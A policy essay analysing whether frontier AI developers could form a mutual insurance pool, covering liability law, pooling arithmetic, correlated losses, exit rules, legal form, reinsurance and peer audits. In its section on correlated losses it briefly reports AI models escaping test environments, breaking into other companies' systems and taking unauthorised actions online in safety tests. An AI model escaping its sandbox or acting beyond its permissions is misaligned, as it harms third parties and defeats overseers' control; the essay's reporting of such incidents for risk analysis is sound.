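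Strict liability would also reduce the reward for hiding evidence of carelessness, but not remove it, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused their harm. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating their own models and disclosing what they find. Society relies on them to do both. A mutual that reviewed incidents would face this problem every time it asked a member for documents. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments may need to give companies legal protection when they share information about incidents. Ramakrishnan prefers to have government bodies or neutral experts regulate developers in advance.

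Research on pollution insurance gives Trout's plan some support. Trout reads it as showing that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes leads to more of it, while cover for larger events such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks tends to reduce harm. This fits the argument for a law limited to catastrophes. But tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous, and a leaking tank does far less harm than the AI catastrophes under discussion.

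Trout also says that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers succeeding as regulators involve mutuals. This may be true, but well-known successes are a biased sample. Everen, for example, has been a mutual for more than fifty years, but there is little evidence that it inspects its members.

### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI in a 2025 paper that draws on cyber insurance, probably the closest existing market. In Trout's account, they doubt that insurers could tell careful AI developers from careless ones well enough to price them differently. Premiums would instead depend on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the sectors it sells to. They also found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help customers conceal damaging information after a breach, which reduces claims but prevents other companies from learning from the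 breach.

The research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* illustrates the pricing problem with the example of an insurer that puts two frontier developers in the same tier, although only one tests its models rigorously and releases them in stages. Both pay about the same premium, so the careful developer subsidises the careless one. A legal requirement to insure might make this worse at first, because insurers would have to classify every developer before they had learned how.

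Trout replies that crudely priced insurance is still useful. A developer whose premium rises with the scale of its operations has a reason to deploy less, or more slowly, even if the premium doesn't reward better testing. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company until it takes a particular precaution. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, where a user needs more than a password to log in. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

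Trout cites insurers' past losses as evidence that they can price new catastrophes. Two cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year, less than in earlier years. From 2015 to 2017, even the worst-hit specialist insurers rarely paid out more than about 130 percent of premiums, and they usually recovered within a year or two. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion but did not raise insurance prices much.

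This is good evidence that cyber insurance has been profitable, but weaker evidence that insurers priced catastrophes correctly. By Trout's standard, paying out less than 40 percent of premiums suggests that insurers charged too much. The figure for cyber policies also leaves out the NotPetya losses that fell on ordinary property policies, including a claim of about $1.4 billion by the drug company Merck. Trout acknowledges that most cyber policies still have small limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

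These figures don't show whether insured companies became harder to hack, which was half of the original complaint. CSIS believes cyber insurance matured without the means to verify customers' security or discipline careless ones. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle with criminals who misuse AI, just as they have with hackers. This concession is large because some of the catastrophes Trout's law would cover, such as a biological attack, would probably involve deliberate misuse.

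Trout's wider survey of catastrophes finds that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have thought about, even when the odds are uncertain, and badly with those they haven't. The attacks of September 2001 and the business closures of 2020 surprised them. An inexpensive remedy is to make insurers consider more kinds of disaster. The US Treasury already requires most terrorism insurers to estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost them, and at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. Its 2026 exercise includes a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over several data centres. Daniel Carpenter, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposed asking insurers for similar estimates of AI disasters.

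### Insurers or hired inspectors

In AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory liability insurance and criticises plans for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that would check developers' safety. Weil argues that an inspector that depends on developers for business has reason to be lenient and loses little if it is wrong, whereas an insurer has to pay for the harm. Weil's model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes.

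The argument is persuasive for an outside insurer but less so for a mutual, because the developers would own it and presumably elect its board. They would in a sense be choosing their own inspector, although the mutual would be spending their money. A member would gain from strict inspection of its competitors but lose from strict inspection of itself, and NEIL's board has the same conflict. Trout hopes a minimum credit rating would stop members from pressing the mutual to charge too little. A rating agency might well notice low premiums but would be much less likely to notice an easy safety test.

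Weil also disagrees with some of the others about punitive damages. Trout and colleagues suggest that limiting them would make catastrophes easier to insure. Weil wants to expand them, so that a developer that narrowly avoids a catastrophe pays for the risk it took. This would give developers a reason to take precautions before a catastrophe happened, but insurers dislike unpredictable awards, and a mutual's members would have to share the cost.

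### What lawmakers, insurers and developers have done

Lawmakers seem to have shown more interest in verification than in pooling. California's SB 813, which would have let private bodies certify AI developers, failed, and the FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model law for states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make its developers strictly liable for catastrophes. A state that passed it would supply the strict liability that Trout considers important for a mutual.

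Insurers have mostly moved the other way, excluding AI from ordinary policies. Trout and colleagues encourage some of these exclusions. They want insurers to exclude the AI catastrophes they now cover by accident, to make the gap in coverage visible, and then to build the data, tests and standards needed to fill it. They think businesses using AI agents could buy coverage with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperated. For developers, the report lists a mutual among several ideas worth exploring and leaves the full design to a later paper.

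The clearest sign of interest among developers is that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI put their names to that report. In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani were still writing about a mutual in hypothetical terms. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, which Trout's proposed law would forbid.

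## Whether a pool of AI developers could pay its losses and keep its members

The existing pools differ in size, in what they cover and in how easily their members can leave.

| Pool | Members | Similarity of risks | Main cover | Assessment | Exit rule | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEIL | About 70 in 2004 | Mostly reactors of a few designs | First-party | Up to 10 times the yearly premium | NEIL can bill for each old policy year for six more years | Federal rules require the cover, and NEIL sells nearly all of it |
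| Price-Anderson | 95 reactors | Large reactors only | Third-party | Up to about $166 million per reactor for one accident | Owners still owe for accidents during their membership | Federal law |
| Everen | 74 | Energy companies in 16 sectors | Mostly first-party | Members repay all losses over five years | Leavers pay their remaining instalments at once | None |
| AEGIS | 364 | Gas and electric utilities | Both | None, apart from retrospective premium plans | Leavers owe unpaid premiums and anything due under those plans | None |
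| Shipowners' clubs | 12 clubs with most of the world's ocean-going tonnage | Ships of many types | Third-party | Supplementary calls | Release call | Nearly all major oil ports demand the cover |

A pool of frontier AI developers would be smaller than any of these mutuals. AI Frontiers names five companies that might buy catastrophe bonds: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. MPC, a mutual for law firms, has lasted with only nine members, but those firms employ more than 7,000 lawyers, who mostly make their mistakes separately. Each AI developer relies on a handful of models, so a flaw in one model could cause many losses at once.

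AI developers do similar work, so they might accept paying for one another's losses more readily than Everen's utilities did after the 2005 hurricanes. But companies that build similar products by similar methods are also more likely to have the same accident at the same time.

The pool would mostly sell third-party cover, and its largest claims would probably come from people who had never dealt with the developer. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit a customer's claims to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. That limit would not apply to people who had never agreed to the terms. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing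 power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the case.

### Five members and a $2 billion limit

Suppose five developers form a pool with a limit of $2 billion each, the minimum in Trout's proposed mandate. Each has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that uses up its limit. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has the claims data to replace them. The AI losses CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

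The fair premium, which covers only expected losses, is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million a year for each member. The pool would collect $100 million a year and need 20 years to save enough for one full loss. The chance that at least one member has a loss is 4.9 percent in any given year and 63 percent over 20 years. The pool would therefore probably need extra money before it had finished saving.

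If the pool copied NEIL's maximum assessment of ten times the premium, it could bill each member $200 million. That would raise $1 billion, half of one loss. NEIL's assessments in 2003 would have covered about three-fifths of a full property loss, but NEIL also had a surplus built up over decades.

Tying the assessment to the premium makes little sense for a new pool, because the premium is mostly a guess. Trout thinks commercial insurers might charge 6 percent of the limit. At that rate, each member would pay $120 million a year, and the same tenfold assessment would raise $6 billion. A simpler rule would fix the maximum assessment in dollars, as the Price-Anderson Act does. If the fund were empty, each of the five members would have to pay $400 million to cover one full loss.

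Pooling doesn't change a member's average cost, which is $20 million a year whether it joins or not. It makes the cost less variable. If members split all losses equally, the spread of each member's yearly cost is:

spread = L × √( p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ] )

L is the limit, p is each member's yearly chance of a full loss, and N is the number of members. ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two members' losses, which is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The spread is a standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average. Inside the square brackets, 1/N is the part of the risk that shrinks as members join, and the rest comes from shared causes and remains however many join.

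| Members | Each member's bill for one full loss | Spread if losses are independent | Spread if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $199 million | $199 million |
| 3 | $667 million | $115 million | $162 million |
| 5 | $400 million | $89 million | $154 million |
| 70 | $29 million | $24 million | $142 million |

If five members' losses are independent, pooling cuts the spread of each member's losses by more than half. If the correlation between their losses is ρ = 0.5, pooling cuts the spread by less than a quarter, and even a pool as large as NEIL could do little better.

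A correlation of 0.5 means that if one developer has a full loss, each of the others has about a 50 percent chance of one in the same year, instead of 1 percent. On average, two of the other four would also have full losses, so the pool would owe about $6 billion, or $1.2 billion per member. If all five had full losses, each would pay in $2 billion and get $2 billion back.

### What could hit several developers at once

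CSIS worries most that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that use it. The developer's loss could be enormous, but the pool would pay at most $2 billion of it. Weaknesses that its members share are a greater danger to the pool.

Some of these weaknesses could come from shared methods. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways and copy each other's successful techniques, so a flaw in a common safety method could go unnoticed in all their models. The accidents of summer 2026 look like a mild example. Models from three of the five developers misbehaved in much the same way within a few weeks, though according to CSIS none of the summer's breakouts did substantial harm. A few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Meta disclosed that one of its models had got online and broken into another company's systems in a comparable test. In August,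 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

Developers also share suppliers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A break-in at one of these companies could expose several developers' models or customers at once. Some suppliers are also shareholders. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If Anthropic had a catastrophe, Google could lose money as a shareholder and then have to help cover the pool's losses as a member.

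Attackers could also cause correlated losses. CSIS cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the usual time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A gang that found a way into one developer's systems could try it on the other four before they fixed the flaw. Customers banned by one developer for misusing its models can also open accounts with another. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules, though many of those breaches may have been harmless.

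These examples make it hard to believe that ρ is zero, but they don't show whether it is nearer 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.1, the spread for five members would be $105 million, so pooling would still provide most of its benefit.

The pool could cap what it pays for one cause, as NEIL and Everen do. With a cap of $2 billion, no shared accident could cost a member more than $400 million in assessments, but if two developers had full losses from the same accident, each would receive only $1 billion. The members would also have to agree on what counts as one cause, which is easier for a hurricane, with its name and date, than for a cyberattack. If attackers used the same technique against two developers three weeks apart, the victims would argue for two events and the other three members for one.

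### Which developers could pay

Most of the five developers could easily pay $400 million. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*), so that payment would equal about three days of its net spending.

Anthropic's finances are stronger than its net loss suggests. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) gives that loss as $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $33.24 billion. But Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half loss was an accounting charge, made because notes that investors could convert into shares had risen in value. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over those six months. It then received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from the private one.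 Added to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted beforehand, this comes to nearly $250 billion, before fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since.

The largest technology companies hardly need a pool of this size. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026. One day of that spending, about $2.3 billion, is more than the pool would pay for a catastrophe.

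Wealth also makes it hard to decide how much each member should pay. The pool could charge members by revenue. The figures below for Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, come from *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期* (罗, 2026), a Chinese business news round-up. Those for OpenAI come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic's revenue is its nine-month total minus its six-month total.

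| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Financial result for the quarter | Share of a $2 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | Net profit of $26.2 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Microsoft | $92.3 billion | Operating profit of $45.9 billion | $750 million |
| Anthropic | About $17 billion | Operating loss of $567 million | $140 million |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Operating loss of about $13.5 billion | $80 million |

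If members shared losses in proportion to total revenue, Alphabet would pay about 13 times as much as OpenAI for a loss that OpenAI caused. Alphabet would surely object that most of its revenue comes from advertising. AI revenue would be a fairer measure, but Alphabet and Microsoft sell AI inside other products, so they could argue for years about how much of their revenue to count. Equal shares of $500 million would be simpler and would give OpenAI more reason to be careful.

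If members paid equal shares, a start-up with $1 billion in cash would owe $400 million for a competitor's accident. Everen limits most small members' cover to a tenth of their assets, which would give this start-up $100 million of cover. That protects the other members, but a small company's model might do as much harm as a large one's, and its victims would then have far less insurance money to claim.

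A pool could ask members for security in advance. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so under NEIL's rule it would have to set money aside or pay a bank to guarantee its share. Everen's collateral rule covers members with more than 30 percent of a premium pool. Under the revenue formula, it would apply to Alphabet and Microsoft, the two members most able to pay.

The timing of a bill could matter more than its size. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, and Dina reports that it has given investors more time to complete a $20 billion funding round. AI Frontiers expects AI shares to fall sharply after any catastrophe large enough to trigger its proposed bonds. A company that depends on new investment would then owe money to the pool just as investors were becoming less willing to provide it. Even Alphabet spent more cash than it brought in for the second quarter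 in a row, though it has large profits and could cut back on data centres if it had to.

These problems grow with the size of the pool. A $2 billion limit is affordable because it is small compared with what developers already spend. CSIS discusses an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, which could make a real difference to victims. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $4 billion, about what OpenAI burns in a month. Even if the pool spread payment over seven years, roughly as Price-Anderson does, each developer would owe more than $570 million a year, and the pool would depend on all five still existing to pay it.

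### Developers that stay outside

Chinese developers would have little reason to join. In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for technology companies, which name AI as a priority and call for a national system of risk reserves. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content has infringed someone's intellectual property, image or reputation. That policy is not catastrophe cover, but CSIS says Chinese insurers face little litigation over claims, so developers there may feel less need for high coverage limits. An American-led pool would also want to inspect Chinese developers, which neither the American nor the Chinese government would be likely to welcome.

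Companies that release their models openly would be difficult to insure even if they wanted to join. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't see how people use it, remove a dangerous ability or switch off the copies. The pool could inspect the model before release, but it could do almost nothing to reduce the risk afterwards. Other members might reasonably refuse to share that liability, or charge a much higher premium for it.

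The pool would owe nothing for an accident at a developer outside the pool, but its members could still suffer. If an outsider's openly released model helped someone attack a power grid, customers and investors might desert the whole industry, and courts might become stricter with every developer. Members would then be less able to pay into the pool, even though it had received no claims.

### Who would leave after a large loss

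Suppose Larch, one of the five developers in the pool, causes a $2 billion loss in the first year. Each member owes $400 million, which the pool collects in five yearly instalments of $80 million. The pool also doubles its estimate of each member's risk, so the fair premium rises from $20 million to $40 million a year. Another member, Willow, believes its yearly chance of a loss is only half a percent, so it values the cover at $10 million a year.

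| Rule | Willow's debt for Larch's loss if it leaves after one instalment | Effect on Willow's choice |
|---|---|---|
| No exit charge | None | Leaving saves $320 million now and $30 million a year |
| Withdrawal premium | $320 million, due at once | Leaving saves only the $30 million a year |
| Legal mandate | $320 million | Willow must stay, find equivalent cover or stop building frontier models |

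Without a withdrawal premium, the other four members would each have to pay an extra $80 million to cover Willow's unpaid instalments. The withdrawal premium also makes leaving harder for a member that is short of cash, since Willow would have to find $320 million immediately. But it doesn't remove Willow's reason to leave, because Willow owes the same amount whether it stays or leaves and still thinks the new premium is too high.

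Willow's departure would then raise each remaining member's share of the next full loss from $400 million to $500 million, and a second departure would raise it to $667 million. One departure from a pool of five equal members raises the others' shares by 25 percent. When nine members left Everen in January 2007, the others' shares rose by only about 14 percent, because the nine held about 12 percent of its weighted assets.

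Larch would want to stay, because no other insurer would be eager to insure it. The other members could expel it or refuse to renew its policy. The company most likely to cause another catastrophe would then have no cover for one, as with AEGIS's plan to exclude California's four big utilities from its extra wildfire cover.

A very large developer might leave even if it thought the premium was fair, because it can pay its own losses. Other members might leave if ordinary insurers came back. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialised market should develop as it did for cyber risks. If they are right, commercial insurers would presumably make their best offers to the developers that looked safest, which are the members a pool most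 needs to keep.

Liability claims can take years to settle, so the pool could hold a departing member's collateral until the claims closed. This would be safer than accepting a single withdrawal premium based on an estimate.

A mandate would do more to keep members in the pool, provided it left the largest companies no easy alternative. If a company could satisfy the law by showing that it had $2 billion in the bank, Google and Microsoft would do so, and the pool would be left with the members least able to pay. This is a good reason for Trout's proposed ban on captives, which large companies could otherwise use to avoid the pool in much the same way. Congress could not force a foreign developer to join, but it could require any company that sells frontier models in the United States to carry insurance.

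Private buyers might help compel developers to join the pool. Tankers need liability cover to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. According to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used this requirement against Iran in 2012 by cutting off insurance for ships that carried its oil. Cloud marketplaces could impose a similar requirement by refusing to sell models from developers outside the pool. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run such marketplaces, compete with the developers they would be policing, and a developer they shut out might well sue. Large customers have less power than oil terminals do. CSIS reports that these customers routinely accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few frontier models to choose from.

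### The legal form

In the United States, the obvious form for the pool is a risk retention group, a liability insurer owned by policyholders in similar businesses. The federal Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 lets such a group operate across the country with a licence from one state, which suits a handful of developers that want to avoid seeking approval in all 50. The Act limits the group to liability cover, so it couldn't insure a member's own data centre. State guaranty funds also don't protect the group's policyholders if it fails.

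Bermuda offers more freedom, and NEIL and Everen are both Bermuda companies. Chambers' *Insurance & Reinsurance 2026* (2026) explains that the Insurance Act of 1978 governs anyone who carries on insurance business in or from Bermuda. The Act defines insurance to include contracts that pay a sum when a loss event occurs. A mutual there could probably sell policies that pay after a measurable event, such as a power cut of a certain size, without waiting for a court to settle damages.

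The members wouldn't have to move to the islands. NEIL runs its business from Delaware, and the shipowners' club Skuld (2026) held its Bermuda association's 2026 annual meeting in Copenhagen. If Congress or a state required the cover, federal or state regulators would have to accept a policy from an offshore insurer. There is a precedent, because NEIL has a Delaware licence and the NRC accepts its policies.

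Voting rules need more care in a small mutual than in a large one. Three of five members could outvote the other two on premiums, exclusions or who may stay. Bermuda's Companies Act of 1981 lets shareholders petition the courts if a company treats them oppressively, but a lawsuit between two AI developers would be a slow way to settle a disputed bill. NEIL protects members better by preventing bye-law changes from raising the assessment in a policy they have already signed.

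### Money from outside the industry

A pool of five AI developers would need outside money more than the older mutuals do, because it would have so few members to share a loss. Reinsurance is the usual source. AEGIS charged $2.98 billion in premiums in 2025 and kept $1.90 billion, passing more than a third to reinsurers. NEIL gets some of its reinsurance through a pool that ANI runs, and ANI's member insurers can choose whether to join that pool.

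Reinsurers would be much warier of AI. They can't study a frontier model if its developer restricts access to it, and Gallagher Re wrote in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". At Trout's estimate of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, $500 million of cover for one developer would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. A reinsurer would charge more to cover whichever of the five developers had a loss first. It might also exclude losses from a shared cause, and the pool would then have to pay those losses itself, though they are the ones it could least afford.

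Catastrophe bonds would bring in other investors, but they would be expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that a bond loses an average of 2 percent of its value to disasters each year, and that investors would want that 2 percent plus four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The yearly cost is therefore 10 to 14 percent of the money raised. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could raise between $350 million and $500 million, at most a quarter of one full loss in the example. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but that depends on regulators, developers and investors all taking an interest.

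The price also depends on which loss the bonds cover. In the example, at least one member has a full loss in 4.9 percent of years. By AI Frontiers' formula, a $500 million bond that paid for the first loss would cost between $120 million and $170 million a year, more than the $100 million the pool collects in fair premiums. A bond that paid only after a second loss in the same year would be far cheaper if losses were independent, because a second loss would occur about once in a thousand years. At a correlation of 0.5, it would occur at least once in 200 years, so investors who expected members to fail together would charge more.

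The government could cover the largest losses. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop in which private insurance would pay about $500 million, followed by the industry's pool and then the federal government, but wait for better data on losses before fixing the amounts. Britain set up a comparable scheme for terrorism, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombings in London had driven reinsurers away. Pool Re's *Membership Agreement* (2024) describes it as a mutual reinsurer meant to keep insurance available to businesses. In 2018 Pool Re extended its cover to physical damage from cyberterrorism. Its members, however, are insurers that collect premiums from many businesses, whereas an AI pool would have only the developers.

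Expecting a federal rescue could make developers less careful and less willing to pay for a large pool of their own, a problem Trout calls charity hazard. A federal backstop that starts only above tens of billions of dollars in losses would reduce this danger, because developers would lose a great deal before taxpayers paid anything.

Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. The drug company Merck fought its insurers until January 2024 over whether a war exclusion barred its claim for the NotPetya cyberattack. Disputes over an AI backstop could be harder to settle. If three developers' models failed in similar ways over several months, someone would have to decide whether that was one catastrophe or three, and whether the total losses were large enough to release federal money.

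## Whether AI developers would monitor each other, and whether it would make AI safer

Economists have long argued that insurers owned by their customers should suffer fewer losses than insurers owned by outside shareholders. If that held for AI, a pool of developers might prevent some accidents as well as pay for them. The theory has some historical support, mostly from ordinary property insurance, where an inspector could examine a warehouse without learning much that would help a competitor.

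### Why a mutual might have fewer losses

Henry Hansmann compared mutual and shareholder-owned insurers in an often-cited 1985 article. Outside shareholders gain when customers pay more or collect less. This conflict between owners and customers mostly disappears in a mutual, and the members keep whatever their safety research saves. Trout, who draws on Hansmann, adds that members know more about each other's risks than an outsider does, which helps a mutual set accurate prices and detect fraud. Peer pressure is also an inexpensive way to enforce standards.

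Smith and Stutzer (1995), in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, built a formal model and compared it with the history of insurance. They concluded that mutuals arose to deal with moral hazard and with uncertainty about how large the whole group's losses would be. Pooling can't remove that uncertainty, so a mutual leaves it with the members. Smith and Stutzer also argued that the contracts mutuals offer are better explained by gaps in information than by conflicts between owners, managers and customers.

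Their theory is more about contracts than inspections. A mutual could have low losses because its policies make members pay part of the cost of accidents, even if members never checked on each other.

The best historical comparison comes from Sweden. *Variation in organizational form across lines of property insurance* (Lilljegren and Andersson, 2014) compares insurers' claims between 1913 and 1939 with the losses they had anticipated. Mutuals did better on average, and their advantage was clearer in fire and marine insurance than in vehicle and specialised property insurance. This supports the theory, but the reason may be that careful owners preferred mutuals, as careful law firms seem to.

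Lilljegren and Andersson started from the idea that mutuals suit risks that are similar but poorly understood, while shareholder-owned insurers are better placed to take on varied and volatile ones. Frontier AI developers' risks are similar and poorly understood, which would favour a mutual, but their losses could also be extremely volatile, which would favour shareholder-owned insurers. Swedish shareholder-owned insurers coped with riskier business by buying more reinsurance and selling several kinds of cover, and an AI pool would struggle to do either.

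### What a safer rival is worth

Consider again the pool of five developers with a $2 billion limit. Suppose an inspection cuts one member's yearly chance of a full loss from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The average saving is:

0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million a year

The members share losses equally, so each gains $400,000 a year, including the one that became safer. A developer with Anthropic's recent revenue of about $17 billion a quarter takes in that much about every three minutes.

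Suppose the inspectors want this developer to hold back a new model for a week of extra tests, and that releasing it on time would have raised the week's revenue by 1 percent. The developer would lose about $13 million in revenue by waiting. The 1 percent is a guess, and revenue isn't profit, but a model that was clearly ahead of its rivals could easily bring in more. The other four members' combined savings from the first year wouldn't be enough to compensate the developer.

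| What is at stake for a developer with Anthropic's revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Its share of the pool's saving when one member's risk falls by 0.1 percentage points | $0.4 million a year |
| One week's delay, if it costs 1 percent of that week's revenue | $13 million, once |
| The same fall in risk, if the accident would also cost this developer a month's revenue | $5.7 million a year |
| The same fall in risk, if the accident would also cost it a year's revenue | $68 million a year |

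The pool also gains far less from safety than the public does. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, cutting its annual chance by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million a year to the public. The pool saves only $2 million a year, because its policy pays at most $2 billion. On these figures, the week's delay costs more than it saves the pool but far less than it is worth to the public.

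Sharing one team of inspectors would make more sense than having each developer watch four rivals. If the team cut each member's risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the pool would save $10 million a year, so members could justify spending up to that amount on inspections. INPO, the reactor owners' inspection body, had a budget of $99 million in 2010. An AI inspectorate with that budget would have to eliminate almost all of each member's risk to pay for itself through lower claims.

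The last two rows of the table show a stronger reason to monitor. Trout warns of an "AI Three Mile Island", an accident that turns the public and regulators against every developer. After Fukushima, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, and foreign accidents helped anti-nuclear movements succeed in Germany and Switzerland. A developer that expected a similar backlash would have 14 to 170 times as much at stake in its rivals' safety as it would from the pool's claims.

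Developers already have a stake in each other's safety, even without a pool. They also have a reason to leave safety work to others, since a developer that cuts corners still benefits from the trust its more careful rivals earn. A small accident at one developer may even help its rivals by sending them customers. Developers share an interest only in preventing accidents so bad that customers stop distinguishing between companies.

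The nuclear precedent is discouraging. Trout notes in a footnote that Congress made reactor owners share liability in 1975, yet they created no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. Trout also says they had no mutual, but that is not quite right, because some of them had founded Nuclear Mutual in 1973. By 1979 many owners had both a mutual and shared liability, and safety practices across the industry were still very poor.

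A mutual might do more good by giving developers a way to make decisions together. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning companies each decide alone whether to do something risky, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it. If three of the five had to agree before any could release it, the chance would fall below 1 percent.

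Trout suggests that electing a mutual's board is the closest that competitors could feasibly get to voting on each other's behaviour. The real benefit would be smaller than in the example, because developers read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes. Rivals would also have commercial reasons to vote against a good model.

### What a reviewer would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what an inspection would involve. Its many contributors include Trout and Dattani of the insurer AIUC. It proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

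They argue that auditors should examine the whole company rather than only test the finished model. A model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it, and a good safety test achieves little if managers ignore the result. Auditors would therefore need access to staff, records of decisions, the model's internal workings, its training, and the allocation of computing power, much of which would also be useful to a competitor.

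| What the reviewer needs | Why it matters to the pool | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | They show what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards hold | How capable an unreleased model is, and how the developer tests it |
| Incident records | They reveal near misses before a large claim arrives | Customers' problems, and evidence for a lawsuit |
| Security arrangements | A stolen model could cause losses that its developer cannot stop | Where the model is stored and how to reach it |
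| Release decisions | They show whether managers act on warnings | Launch dates, commercial plans and internal disagreements |

A developer could show rivals many test results for a model already on sale, since they could run similar tests themselves. It would be much more reluctant to show them an unreleased model or the training method behind it. Developers would probably refuse to give each other a list of their security weaknesses, and the pool shouldn't want them to, because one careless reader could then expose all five developers.

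These inspections would also go out of date much faster than inspections of a reactor. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as company culture, along with a new review after each major release or serious incident and automated checks in between.

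Even then, the pool would have to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best audits available in January 2026, and they wanted the leading developers to reach the second level soon. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. They judged that neither the third nor the fourth was feasible yet.

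### Staff, borrowed engineers and outside auditors

The simplest way to protect secrets is for the mutual to employ its own inspectors and tell members only what they need to know. The largest mutual for law firms uses permanent staff to keep some claims information from rival firms. An AI inspector could tell the board that a member had failed a security standard without describing the weakness. But the board would then have to trust the inspectors' judgement, and much of a mutual's supposed advantage is that its members understand the risk themselves.

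The mutual would also have to recruit people who can judge frontier models, most of whom work for its members. Trout suggests borrowing engineers, as INPO does. Reactor engineers can take maintenance ideas home without harming the plant they reviewed, but an AI engineer could learn the reviewed company's best training method and would remember it even under a strict confidentiality agreement.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because AI researchers often change employers anyway, and California generally won't enforce contracts that stop them from joining a competitor. Still, a developer that tolerates losing secrets when someone resigns may not want to let rivals' employees in. Borrowed engineers could instead write standards and investigate accidents, while permanent staff inspected unreleased models.

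Outside auditors are the third option. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise material that no outsider may read. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before changing jobs between auditing and a developer.

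The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy analyst Dean Ball have each proposed a system in which the state licenses private verifiers that compete to certify AI developers. Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets". An article in AI Frontiers objects that such verifiers have reason to be lenient with the companies that hire them, and this objection also applies to a risk pool.

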